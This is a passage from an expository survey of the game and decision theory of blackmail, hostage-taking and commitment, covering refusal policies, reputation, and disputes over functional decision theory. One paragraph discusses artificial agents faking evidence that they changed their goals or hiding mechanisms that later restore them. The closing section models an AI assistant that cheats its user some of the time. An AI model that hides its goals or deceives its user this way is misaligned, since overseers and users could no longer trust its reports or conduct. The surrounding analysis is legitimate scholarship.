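Above this amount it offers less than he asks, and if the demand is high enough it offers nothing. The kidnapper does best to demand this amount, and his average profit is then aW/(1 + a) − qX. If this is negative, he does not kidnap anybody.

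Suppose that W is 100, as in the blackmail game, a is one half and q is 20%. The kidnapper demands about 41.7 and gets it. Because the police recover the money one time in five, the family loses about 33.3 on average, less than the 50 it would expect to lose if it offered nothing. The kidnapping is worthwhile for him unless he loses more than about 167 by being caught.

If the police double their success rate to 40%, the ransom rises to about 55.6, because the family is more likely to get its money back and so is willing to pay more. The kidnapper's average income stays at 33.3, but his risk of punishment doubles, so a loss of more than about 83 is now enough to deter him. Iqbal and colleagues changed the model so that the police can try harder when the hostage has been killed, and found that this extra effort makes kidnapping less attractive without making the family willing to pay more.

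Selten's family cannot commit itself in advance. If it could, and the kidnapper knew that it would offer nothing, he would expect only losses from taking the hostage and would not do it. Once he has the hostage, however, the family loses 33.3 on average if it pays and 50 if it refuses, so it pays. If a were zero, the family would pay nothing, as in the backward induction solution to the blackmail game. The model takes the kidnapper's temper as given, and the ransom depends heavily on how violent the family thinks he is. With a at one tenth, he could demand only about 11.4.

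### Lapan and Sandler on no-negotiation pledges

Governments that promise never to bargain with hostage-takers are trying to make the commitment that Selten's family lacks. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to bind itself this way. In their game, which Sandler and Arce summarize, the government first decides how much to spend on protection. More spending makes an attempt more likely to fail before the terrorists secure any hostages. The terrorists then estimate their chances of taking hostages and of winning concessions, and attack if they expect to gain. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, a successful attack that wins concessions or one that wins none.

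Protection and refusal can partly replace each other. In the blackmail game, suppose that only one attempt in ten delivers the threat, and that failed attempts also cost the threatener 1. Each delivered threat then costs 10 to make on average. The target can now pay up to 40% of the time and still deter threats, compared with 22% before, so refusing 60% of the time keeps it as safe as refusing 78% of the time did.

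According to Sandler and Arce, a pledge not to negotiate works as intended if four assumptions hold:

- The terrorists believe the pledge.
- Neither side lacks information that matters, and in particular the government knows beforehand what refusing will cost it.
- The terrorists gain only if the government gives them what they demand.
- The government spends enough on protection to prevent any hostage-taking from succeeding.

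They consider each of these doubtful in practice. The fourth looks stronger than necessary if the other three are true, since terrorists who want only concessions and expect none would have no reason to take hostages, even if doing so were easy. Protection matters when one of the other assumptions fails.

The second assumption fails because a government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostages will be. If the terrorists seize somebody important enough, refusing may be worse for the government than giving in, and it will regret the pledge. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan in advance but not when the time comes to follow it. Sandler and Arce point out that the Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and that Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974. Terrorists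 who foresee this will doubt the pledge from the beginning, which undermines the first assumption too. Lapan and Sandler considered whether the harm to its reputation could make a government keep its word.

The third assumption fails for groups that want publicity or martyrdom. They may gain from a hostage-taking that wins no concessions, or even from one that fails at the start. They resemble the threatener who profits from carrying out a threat, except that their benefit doesn't have to come from later victims who pay. A group that values publicity highly enough will attack even when it is certain that the government will never concede.

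Lapan and Sandler returned to the subject in 1993 with a model in which the government does not know how strong the terrorists are. A strong group can eventually force the government to surrender, so resisting one only adds to the damage. The government learns something from the scale of the first attacks, but a weak group can spend most of its resources early to look strong. In that model the government does better by surrendering when the first attacks exceed a certain level than by never surrendering, even though it sometimes gives in to a group it could have outlasted.

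## Making a refusal believable: binding devices and reputation

A target can know that a policy of refusing would deter threats and still be unable to keep to it. In the blackmail game, once a threatener has bound itself to do the harm unless paid, the target saves 60 by dropping the policy and paying. A threatener who foresees this will ignore the target's announced policy. Some decision theorists argue that a target can still hold firm, because refusing is the rational choice. The older remedies all try to remove or outweigh the 60 that the target saves by paying.

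### Contracts and laws that block payment

The target could copy Schelling's house buyer and bet with a third party that it will never pay. If the target would lose 100 by refusing, a demand of 40 is worse to pay than to refuse only when the forfeit is more than 60. A forfeit of 61 is enough for that demand, but a threatener who asked for 38 would still get it, because the target would lose only 99 by paying. A forfeit of 100 makes refusing the better choice for every demand, provided the threatener has nothing worse to threaten.

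Such a bet is a weak commitment because the two people who made it can cancel it. Suppose the threat has arrived and the target is about to refuse. Its betting partner will collect nothing if it does, so the target could offer the partner 20 for a release, then pay the 40. The target loses 60 instead of 100, and the partner gains 20. A threatener who expects them to make this deal will make the threat anyway. The target can make a release harder to get by betting with many people at once, or with someone who has their own reason to enforce the bet, such as a trade association whose other members would receive more threats if this one paid.

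A target can also put its money out of reach. A company might keep its funds in an account that takes a month to release large sums, or one that requires the signature of a trustee who is not allowed to approve ransoms. The threatener can respond by setting a later deadline, asking for something other than money, or approaching somebody else who cares about the target and can pay.

A law against paying, of the kind some governments have tried, is harder to escape by private agreement. But the fine has to be large enough to make up for payments that nobody discovers. If the authorities discover one payment in four, the fine must be above 240 to cost the target more than 60 on average. They may discover far fewer than that, because the target and the threatener both want to keep the payment secret. Officials may also be reluctant to punish a sympathetic victim, and a threatener who knows this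 will look for such victims.

All these devices must define the payments they block. A contract that stops the target from paying anybody who threatens harm would also stop it from settling a valid legal claim. But if the contract covers only ransoms, a blackmailer can get around it by billing the payment as a consulting fee.

### Delegates

A much smaller incentive can make a delegate refuse, because the threatened harm falls on somebody else. If the target hands the decision to an agent who earns a fee of 5 only when the target pays nothing, the agent will refuse. The bet needed a forfeit of more than 60 to produce the same refusal.

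In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) studied delegates in an ultimatum game experiment. When the other side could see the delegate's incentives, delegation helped whichever player used it. This is expected for a responder, since a delegate who visibly earns more by holding out makes the responder's refusal credible. But the proposer's share also rose, whether the experimenters required the proposer to use a delegate or left it optional, even though a proposer doesn't need a commitment device because the offer is already final. Perhaps responders were less willing to punish a low offer when the punishment would also hurt the delegate.

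Responders who used a delegate on terms hidden from proposers did worse than responders who decided for themselves. Fershtman and Gneezy explain that proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept a tough offer. Similarly, threateners may take a company's hiring of a ransom negotiator as a sign that it means to settle, unless they know that the negotiator earns nothing from a settlement.

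Visible incentives are still not enough if the target can change them. A target that can dismiss or overrule its agent still faces the choice between 40 and 100. The threatener can also bribe the agent. In the example above, the agent loses 5 by agreeing to pay, so a secret share of 6 out of the 40 would persuade the agent and leave the threatener with 33 after the cost of making the threat.

### Making it costly to back down

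Many commitments only make backing down expensive. A politician who has sworn never to pay ransoms can still pay one, at the price of some embarrassment. Abhinay Muthoo's *A Bargaining Model Based on the Commitment Tactic* (1996) concerns two people who each announce a demand and then pay a cost if they settle for less, with a larger cost for a larger retreat. If each dollar of retreat costs one player an extra *a* dollars and the other an extra *b*, the first player's share is

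(1 + a) / (2 + a + b).

Suppose two players are haggling over $10. If retreating from a demand costs the first player an extra $1 for each dollar conceded and costs the second nothing extra, the first gets two-thirds, or about $6.67. If retreating costs them both the same, they split the money evenly, however large the cost. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, note that players in models like this always reach a deal, because they know each other's costs and decide for themselves whether to retreat. The commitments therefore affect only how they divide the money.

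Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game announces a minimum of $5 and would lose $2 by accepting less. She will still accept $3, since that leaves her $1 ahead, so the proposer can offer $3. To make the $5 minimum fully credible, the cost of backing down has to be at least $4.

In an experiment reported in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), each responder set a minimum acceptable offer and a cost for backing down from it, and the proposer saw both before making an offer. Proposers offered more when the cost was high enough to make the minimum fully credible, but fewer than 40% of responders chose a cost that high. Women and responders who disliked unequal outcomes were especially likely to choose a lower cost so that they could still back down.

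Responders might have wanted some flexibility in case the proposer also had a firm minimum. To check this, Chen and colleagues told some responders the smallest share their proposer would accept. This did not change how responders committed themselves, so the explanation is unlikely. Whatever their reason, many people passed up an available advantage, and a threatener who hears a vow of refusal has some reason to ask what the speaker would lose by breaking it.

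In the blackmail game, a vow not to pay hurts the target if the penalty for breaking it is too small to stop the target from paying. If the penalty is 50, the target still prefers to pay, because it loses 90 in total instead of 100. The threatener collects its 40 as before, and the target is 50 worse off than without the vow. The vow might help if the threatener could choose its demand freely, since the most it could extract would fall from just under 100 to just under 50. The target may avoid the penalty by paying in secret, but if the threatener expects that, the vow won't deter it.

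### Anger and altered preferences

A target who hates giving in may refuse even without a contract or an agent. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can bind people in this way. In one of his examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase, and going to court to recover it if it were stolen would cost him $300 in lost earnings. A thief who believes the man cares only about money can take the briefcase safely. But if the thief knows the man would be furious and go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and the man never has to lose the $300.

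This works only if other people can recognize the temper before they act. Frank pointed to facial expressions and other signs of emotion that are hard to produce at will. But if everybody trusted these signs completely, good actors could profit by imitating them, so people have reason to stay somewhat suspicious. A blackmailer who deals with the target by email sees none of these signs.

In the blackmail game, the target's dislike of paying would have to be equivalent to a loss of more than 60. In Selten's model, the kidnapper's temper makes the threat believable in the same way. Anger is also a crude way to follow a policy. An angry target may refuse a fair legal claim as readily as a blackmail demand, and a frightened one may pay even if it was certain the day before that it never would.

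Miller and colleagues imagine an artificial agent that deliberately makes itself hate paying extortionists. They argue that an agent will usually want to change its goals only if it expects the change to advance its existing goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of its goals. To meet the last condition, the agent might publish its code, or a group of agents might all let a program read their code and reveal only their goals.

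Other agents would still have good reason to be suspicious. An agent would do best to get the benefits of the change without making it, so it might try to fake the evidence. It might also really change its goals but hide a mechanism that later restores the old ones. After the change, the agent would no longer want its old goals back, so the mechanism would have to work against its wishes, and the agent might not remember installing it. Miller and colleagues expect such agents to spend resources searching themselves for hidden mechanisms.

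An agent that can rewrite its goals also loses less by breaking its word. It could alter itself again to win back trust after breaking its word in public, so others would rely less on its record. Miller and colleagues add that if agents are known to be able to make themselves honest, an agent that doesn't do so will look dishonest. By the same reasoning, a target that could visibly make itself unable to yield, but hasn't, will look like one that gives in.

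### How one refusal can pay for itself

A target without any of these devices may still have a reason to refuse if it expects more threats. Refusing costs 60 more than paying, so deterring one later demand of 40 does not make up the difference, but deterring two leaves the target 20 better off than if it had paid.

A refusal deters later threateners only if they hear about it and take it as a sign of what the target will do next time, rather than concluding, for instance, that the target was short of cash that month. They must then lower their estimate of the chance of payment to 22% or less, the point at which a threat stops being profitable. If any of this fails, the target has lost the extra 60 for nothing.

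Refusing also has to remain worthwhile for the target. Suppose that after each payment there is a fixed chance of another demand, and that a single refusal stops all future demands. Refusing is then better if the chance is above 60%. At exactly 60%, a target that always pays can expect 1.5 further demands, which would cost it the same 60 that it saves by paying now. If the chance stays the same, the target has as much reason to refuse the tenth demand as the first.

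Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *The nature of human altruism*, tested whether people respond to this incentive. In each of two conditions, people played ten ultimatum games, each over 10 units of money and with a new partner. In one condition the proposer could see which offers the responder had rejected in the past, and in the other the proposer could not. In every game the responder stated the smallest offer they would accept.

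Responders who started without a visible record asked for about 3 units on average. As soon as proposers could see their record, the average rose to more than 4, and proposers had to raise their offers. In groups that played the conditions in the opposite order, the average fell as soon as the record disappeared. Of the 94 responders, 82% set a higher threshold when proposers could see their past decisions, and most of the others hardly changed theirs. Responders evidently understood how a reputation could help them, so when they refused offers without one, it was probably not because they mistakenly thought somebody was watching.

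The increase was fairly modest, however. A threshold a little above 4 is still below an even split, although a responder with a known record could in principle have held out for much more. The experiment also tested unfair offers rather than threats, so a responder who refused lost only the few units on offer. A blackmail target who refuses risks losing more than the blackmailer demanded.

In a separate experiment, Fehr and Fischbacher found that proposers whose offer had just been refused raised their next offer by 7% of the total, or 70 cents in a $10 game. Each proposer met a different responder every time, so the higher offer went to someone else. A responder whose refusals are not on record therefore gives up money by refusing, while other responders benefit from the higher offers that follow.

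### Selten's chain-store paradox

Relying on reputation raises a logical problem when everybody knows which threat will be the last. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Selten described a company with a shop in each of 20 towns. One town at a time, a local rival sees what happened in the earlier towns and decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the company earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If the rival opens a shop, the company can either share the market, so that both earn 2, or start a price war, so that both earn 0.

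In the 20th and last town, the company has no later rivals to scare off, so it will share the market. The rival in the 19th town knows this. A price war there cannot change what happens in the 20th, so the company will share the market in the 19th town too. The same argument works all the way back to the first town, so the company never fights, even though fighting the first few rivals to scare off the rest seems the obvious strategy. Every rival opens a shop, and the company earns 40 in total instead of the 100 it would earn if they all stayed out.

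By backward induction, a target facing 20 blackmailers, each bound to carry out its threat, pays every one of them and loses 800. If refusing the first two deterred the other 18, the target would lose only 200. Selten accepted the backward induction as logically correct, but wrote that he would fight if he had to run the chain store himself.

### A small chance that the target is truly unyielding

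David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), showed that the paradox depends on everybody being certain of the company's motives. If rivals think there is a small chance that the company prefers a price war, even an ordinary company can gain by fighting, because rivals cannot tell which kind it is. Sharing the market even once would show them that it does not prefer a price war.

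The same method works for the blackmail game. Suppose each threatener thinks there is some chance that the target is unyielding, meaning that it would refuse no matter what. The last threatener knows that an ordinary target will pay, so it stays silent only if this chance is at least 78%, the refusal rate needed to deter it. The same threshold applies to the threatener before it, because an ordinary target would not lose an extra 60 to save a single later payment of 40. With three threateners left, refusing the first could save an ordinary target two payments, so it will sometimes refuse. This lowers the chance needed to deter the first of the three to 78% of 78%, or about 61%. The chance needed falls by the same proportion each time two more threateners are added.

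| Threateners still to come | Chance of an unyielding target needed to deter the next one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 78% |
| 3 or 4 | 61% |
| 9 or 10 | 29% |
| 19 or 20 | 8.3% |
| 39 or 40 | 0.7% |

If 100 threateners are waiting and they see only a 1% chance that the target is committed to refusing, the first 64 make no threat. They expect even an ordinary target to refuse, to protect its reputation while so many demands could still follow. Threats begin in the last 36 rounds. An ordinary target refuses some of them so that it still might seem committed, but eventually it pays. After that, every remaining threatener knows the target is ordinary and demands its 40.

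A target that expects many demands therefore needs threateners to have only a little doubt about its motives, while one that expects two or three needs them to have a great deal. The calculation also assumes that every threatener sees the target's whole record and reasons correctly about how the others reason. In the model, a single payment permanently destroys the target's reputation. This probably overstates the damage, since real threateners may attribute one payment to unusual circumstances. But the model explains why a target with no objection to paying as such might still spend 100 to avoid a payment of 40.

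### When both sides may be stubborn

A threatener can also build a reputation, as can both sides in a negotiation. Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) models two people haggling over a sum that loses value over time. Each has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning they always demand the same share and never accept less. An ordinary player can pretend to be stubborn, so each waits for the other to give in. The longer a player holds out, the more likely they seem to be truly stubborn.

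Suppose both players demand $7 of the $10, and a month's delay costs 10% of the value. A player who gives in now gets $3, so waiting a month costs about 30 cents. If the other player gives in first, the one who waited gets $7, a gain of $4. Waiting therefore breaks even if the other player has a 7.5% chance of giving in each month, which is the rate at which each gives in at equilibrium. If each began with a 5% chance of being stubborn, the standoff can last about 40 months, after which anybody still holding out must be stubborn. An ordinary player can expect no more than the $3 available by giving in on the first day.

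The split changes if one player starts with a stronger reputation for stubbornness. If the first player is 10% likely to be stubborn and the second 5%, the second would take longer to convince the first that they will never give in. In equilibrium an ordinary second player sometimes gives in at the very start, which happens with an overall probability of one half. The first player then gets $5 on average and the second $3. Patience also helps. An impatient player keeps waiting only if the opponent gives in at a higher rate, so if the opponent hasn't given in, the impatient player concludes sooner that they never will.

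A player can also build a reputation faster by asking for less. Suppose both players again start at 5%, but the first demands $6 while the second still demands $7. By waiting, the second player now delays receiving $4 instead of $3, so each month of silence from the first player is stronger evidence of stubbornness. The second gives in immediately about 53% of the time. The first player can expect about $4.60 and the second $4, compared with $3 each when both demanded $7.

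## Refusing without a binding device: what decision theories say

Contracts, delegates, anger and reputation all work by changing what the target gains or loses by yielding. Suppose the target has none of these. It has signed nothing, has no special dislike of paying, and knows that nobody will ever learn what it did. The threatener has already made the threat and has bound itself to carry it out if the target refuses. The target loses 40 if it pays and 100 if it refuses, and decision theorists disagree about which it should do.

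### The causal and evidential answers

According to causal decision theory, the target should pay. The threat has already arrived, so nothing the target does now can prevent it, and paying saves the target 60. A responder who has been offered $1 should take it for the same reason.

Evidential decision theory, the main traditional rival, tells people to choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. It tells this target to pay, because learning that the target will pay means a loss of 40, while learning that the target will refuse means a loss of 100. The theory counts correlations even where there is no causation, and refusers tend to receive fewer threats, but that correlation doesn't favor refusing here because the target already knows it has been threatened. Likewise, a responder who has already seen the $1 offer accepts it.

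Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about the XOR blackmail, a demand for money without a threat, described in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A homeowner hears a rumor of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, then sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay, or it has termites and the homeowner will not. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would prove that the house has no termites. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't change whether the house has termites. If the rumor has a 10% chance of being true, both agents lose an average of $100,000 to termites, but the evidential agent loses another $900 on average by paying whenever the house has none.

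### Mechanical blackmail

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, is the best-known logical decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it in a philosophy journal. A functional decision theorist asks which output of their decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where somebody runs that procedure or accurately models it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum. A threatener who predicts the target's choice by following the target's reasoning is like the second calculator, so if that reasoning had ended in refusal, the threatener would have predicted refusal.

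Their main example is "mechanical blackmail". A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that sends the target a letter and then publishes the information unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay, and she predicts perfectly.

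Causal and evidential agents both pay, because the program is already running and they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and targets them. Either agent would have paid up to $1,000 beforehand for a device that made it refuse.

A functional decision theorist compares two policies instead:

| Target's policy on receiving the letter | What the blackmailer does | Target's loss |
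| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Predicts payment and starts the program | $1,000 |
| Refuse | Predicts refusal and leaves the program alone | $0 |

The target refuses because refusing is better, so the blackmailer never sends the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an agent that reasons this way does not need binding devices, because it already acts as it would have bound itself to act.

Before she decides whether to start the program, the blackmailer has to predict what the target would do with the letter in hand. If the target would pay once it saw the letter, she starts the program. The target's response to the letter therefore matters, even though a perfect predictor would never send the letter to a refuser.

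### How accurate the prediction must be

With an imperfect predictor, some refusers get the letter and suffer the full harm. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that, 0.09% of the time, the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A refuser then loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 that a payer loses. They therefore argue that the target should refuse even when it has the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. They add that it should pay if the chance of error is 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average. The two policies cost the same at an error rate of 0.1%.

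The same comparison works for any threat. Let a be the chance that the target receives the threat if its policy is to pay, and b the chance if its policy is to refuse. With a demand of d and a harm of h, paying costs ad on average and refusing costs bh, so refusing is better when

b/a < d/h.

In the blackmail game, d/h is 40%, the same break-even figure as for a refusal policy adopted in advance. The calculation is the same under logical decision theory, which is distinctive in holding that the target may still use it after the threat has arrived.

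Suppose the threatener predicts correctly with the same probability whether the target would pay or refuse, and makes the threat whenever it predicts payment.

| Accuracy of prediction | Average loss if the target pays | Average loss if the target refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 36 | 10 |
| 80% | 32 | 20 |
| 71.4% | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 60% | 24 | 40 |
| 50% | 20 | 50 |

If the prediction is less than about 71% accurate, a functional decision theorist should pay like everybody else. In the mechanical blackmail, where the harm is a thousand times the demand, refusing is better only if the accuracy is above 99.9%. The ultimatum game requires much less accuracy. Suppose the proposer offers $5 to a responder it expects to hold out for that much, and $1 to one it expects to accept anything. Holding out is better if the proposer is right more than about 56% of the time, because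 refusing a dollar costs so little.

The table assumes that the threatener acts on its predictions, but a poor predictor may do better to ignore them. Suppose half of all targets pay and the threatener's predictions are right 75% of the time. A quarter of the targets it expects to refuse will then pay. Threats are profitable when more than 22% of targets pay, so it also threatens the targets it expects to refuse, and refusing does not prevent the threat. When half of all targets pay, prediction protects refusers only if it is at least 78% accurate. If four in five pay, it has to be about 93.4% accurate.

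Predicting accurately overall isn't enough either. If 95% of people pay, a threatener that assumes everyone will pay is right 95% of the time, but it threatens refusers as often as payers.

### Kavka, Gauthier and Parfit

Philosophers had much the same dispute over nuclear deterrence. Gregory Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) concerns a nation that can probably prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliating would kill innocent people and achieve nothing. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. He also thought that a rational and good person could not form this intention, because they would know they would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate if the attack came. Such a person might therefore have to corrupt themselves to form the intention and protect others.

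The target of blackmail has a selfish version of this problem. It would gain by intending to refuse, but it can hardly intend to do something it expects to have every reason not to do. Kavka isolated this difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. They get the money before the afternoon, whether or not they then drink. By then they will have no reason to drink, and since they know this at midnight, it is hard to see how they could intend to.

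In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier argued that if somebody does best by forming an intention, even after allowing for the risk of having to act on it, then acting on it is rational too. A target who had good reason to adopt a refusal policy would therefore be rational to refuse even after deterrence had failed. But the argument applies equally to threateners. If making a threat was worth the risk, the threatener would be rational to spend 10 carrying it out after a refusal, and backward induction would no longer give the target a reason to dismiss the threat as empty.

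Gauthier changed his mind in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he held that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves a person better off than if they had never adopted it. A farmer who has promised to help with a neighbor's harvest in return for help with his own should keep the promise, because he is still better off than if he had never made it. A threatener whose threat has failed should not carry it out, because it would then lose 11, when it would have lost nothing by never making the threat.

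The same test seems to count against the refuser. When a threat arrives despite the policy, the target loses 100 by refusing, whereas without the policy it would have paid 40. The result changes if the target may count threats that the policy has already prevented. If the policy had prevented two earlier demands of 40, a target without it would have paid 120 across all three, so the refuser would still be ahead. Whether a refusal passes Gauthier's later test therefore depends on how much of the policy's history counts as part of the plan being assessed.

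Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known case against the earlier view. Two people share a desert island, and each can see the other's dispositions. One has become a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this is worse for him. He has a bomb that could destroy the island, and he uses it to make the other work for him. The other escapes by becoming a threat-ignorer, so that threatening him would achieve nothing. The threat-fulfiller later forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and the threat-fulfiller sets off the bomb, killing them both.

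Parfit thought that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse to hand over the coconut. The disposition had freed the man from slavery, but this refusal only got him killed. On Gauthier's earlier view, the refusal was rational because it was rational to have the disposition.

Functional decision theory defends that view more specifically. The threat-ignorer was safe because the other man could see how he would respond to threats, including that he would refuse to hand over the coconut. If he would have handed it over, his disposition to ignore threats would have been weaker, and the other man would have had less of it to see. The final threat resulted from an error, and adopting the policy meant accepting the risk of such errors. Parfit could accept this account of how the disposition worked and still ask why a man should die for a benefit he has already received.

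### The critics of functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In his main example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin somebody, who can prevent this with a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane because the blackmail has already happened, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

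The example requires a blackmailer who is extraordinarily good at telling payers from refusers. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is better only if refusers receive fewer than one threat for every million that payers receive. No human blackmailer is likely to be that accurate, so in practice a functional decision theorist would pay the dollar too. This makes the disagreement less important in practice, but Schwarz can still stipulate such a blackmailer. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

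The forum user dxu replied that the victim is wrong to assume they are real. They might be the hypothetical victim the blackmailer considers when making a prediction, and their decision helps determine which they are. Schwarz answered that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. dxu's argument is more persuasive if the blackmailer runs a simulation so detailed that the simulated victim could not tell it was simulated. It is weak if the blackmailer has only read the victim's old letters.

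Schwarz also questions the claim that functional decision theorists do better. Among people who have been blackmailed, those who pay do better, and refusers come out ahead only if the comparison includes the threats they never received. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might gain over a lifetime by following functional decision theory, but he doesn't think this shows which choice is rational. A designer who wanted a successful agent could also build a causal decision theorist with so much pride that it would rather be ruined than give in.

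A proud agent, however, refuses even blackmailers who would have threatened it no matter what its policy was. Under functional decision theory, the target should pay these blackmailers if the harm is larger than the demand.

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. In his example, a person must take one of two boxes. The left box visibly contains a bomb that will burn them to death if they take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted they would take the right box. She would have left it out if she had predicted the left, and she makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because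 people with that policy almost always find no bomb and save $100. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must recommend paying the $100 and living.

In a comment on MacAskill's critique, the researcher Abram Demski replied that the problem's description includes the chance of not finding a bomb, so a policy should be judged over all the ways the situation could have turned out. By that standard, taking the left box is better unless the person values their life at more than $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill had objected that judging a choice by what one believed beforehand gives absurd results. For example, someone who expected to prefer avocado but has since found that they like hummus better would have to order the avocado sandwich. Demski answered that a policy can respond to new information, and "order whichever I turn out to like" is the better policy even by the earlier beliefs. This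 answers the sandwich objection, but in the bomb case the best policy in advance still requires the rare person who finds a bomb in the left box to take that box and burn.

Another worry is that the theory requires the target to ask what would have happened if its decision procedure had given a different output, and nobody has defined what that means. A procedure's output is a mathematical fact, and Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for determining which events depend on a decision in this way.

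MacAskill gives the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to make one choice and the English another. This predictor may do better than chance without modeling anybody's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the prediction depends on the decision in the sense functional decision theory requires. He also argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. A foreign calculator that shows a minus sign in front of every positive answer could be computing something different, or the sign could just mean "positive". Demski responds that other decision theories face related problems once agents are computer programs that can prove things about their own choices, and that functional decision theory at least addresses them.

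In blackmail, the difficulty matters most when the blackmailer uses general knowledge to guess whether a victim will pay. A blackmailer who picks victims by profession may threaten fewer refusers than payers, but a dentist who decides to refuse does not change what blackmailers believe about dentists. If the prediction would have been the same either way, a and b are equal, and the theory gives this dentist no reason to refuse.

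MacAskill prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately, each by its causal effects. On this view, it can be right to become someone who refuses blackmail but irrational to refuse once threatened, which is close to what Parfit said about the coconut. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a forum post from July 2026, suggests another compromise, which is to treat the reason to refuse as something like cooperation with one's past self, separate from decision theory. This may make the same recommendations easier for critics to accept.

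### When the threatener's choice does not depend on the target's

Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that even if functional decision theory is correct, a threatener may not adopt its best response to a target's firm policy, though people who expect such a policy to settle a conflict often assume it will. A target who means to refuse threats does not choose its own policy as a best response to the threatener's, because that would leave it open to exploitation, and the threatener may reason in the same way. It may set its demand without considering what this target will do, expecting most targets to give in to somebody who cannot be moved.

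For such a threatener, a and b are equal, so refusing is better only if the demand is larger than the harm. In the blackmail game, a functional decision theorist should therefore pay the 40. A policy of never paying follows from the theory only if the theorist also believes that enough threateners choose their victims by predicting what those victims will do.

DiGiovanni doubts that sufficiently intelligent agents reason alike enough for a target's firmness to go together with a threatener's restraint. Two agents can agree on a decision theory and still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence and take different shortcuts in their calculations, so one agent's choice may reveal very little about the other's.

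The most promising reply is that the threatener may have become unresponsive because it predicted that targets would pay an unresponsive threatener. A target who refuses even these threateners removes that reason to become one. This resembles the stricter test for threats, which covers arrangements the threatener made before approaching the target. The reply fails against a threatener who was always unresponsive, or who learned from other victims that most people pay. DiGiovanni also told a commenter that the side making a high demand can use the same argument to tell the target to adjust, which leads back to the commitment race.

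DiGiovanni also disputes the claim that agents who follow a logical decision theory will end up richer. A causal agent who expects blackmail can commit in advance to resisting it and get the same protection. A commenter objected that this concedes the point, since the causal agent would be copying the logical one. DiGiovanni answered that it would do so only where the commitment affects how other people behave. Where it does not, as when the other side has already fixed its demand, holding firm only leaves the agent worse off.

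### When one side can simulate the other

Much of the dispute depends on how a threatener could accurately predict what the target will do. If the target is a computer program, the threatener may be able to run a copy of it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn what the other will do, and then choose its best reply. The simulated player either cannot detect the simulation or cannot react to it.

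In the paper's main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000. If the company is honest, they split a profit of $50,000. If it cheats, it takes all $150,000. Without simulation, the company would probably cheat, so Alice keeps her money in the bank. When she can simulate the assistant for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the company cheats only 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly. Compared with no deal, she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

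The old outcome, in which Alice expects to be cheated and doesn't simulate, is still an equilibrium. In the other equilibrium, the company still cheats occasionally because Alice would stop running simulations if they never revealed any cheating.

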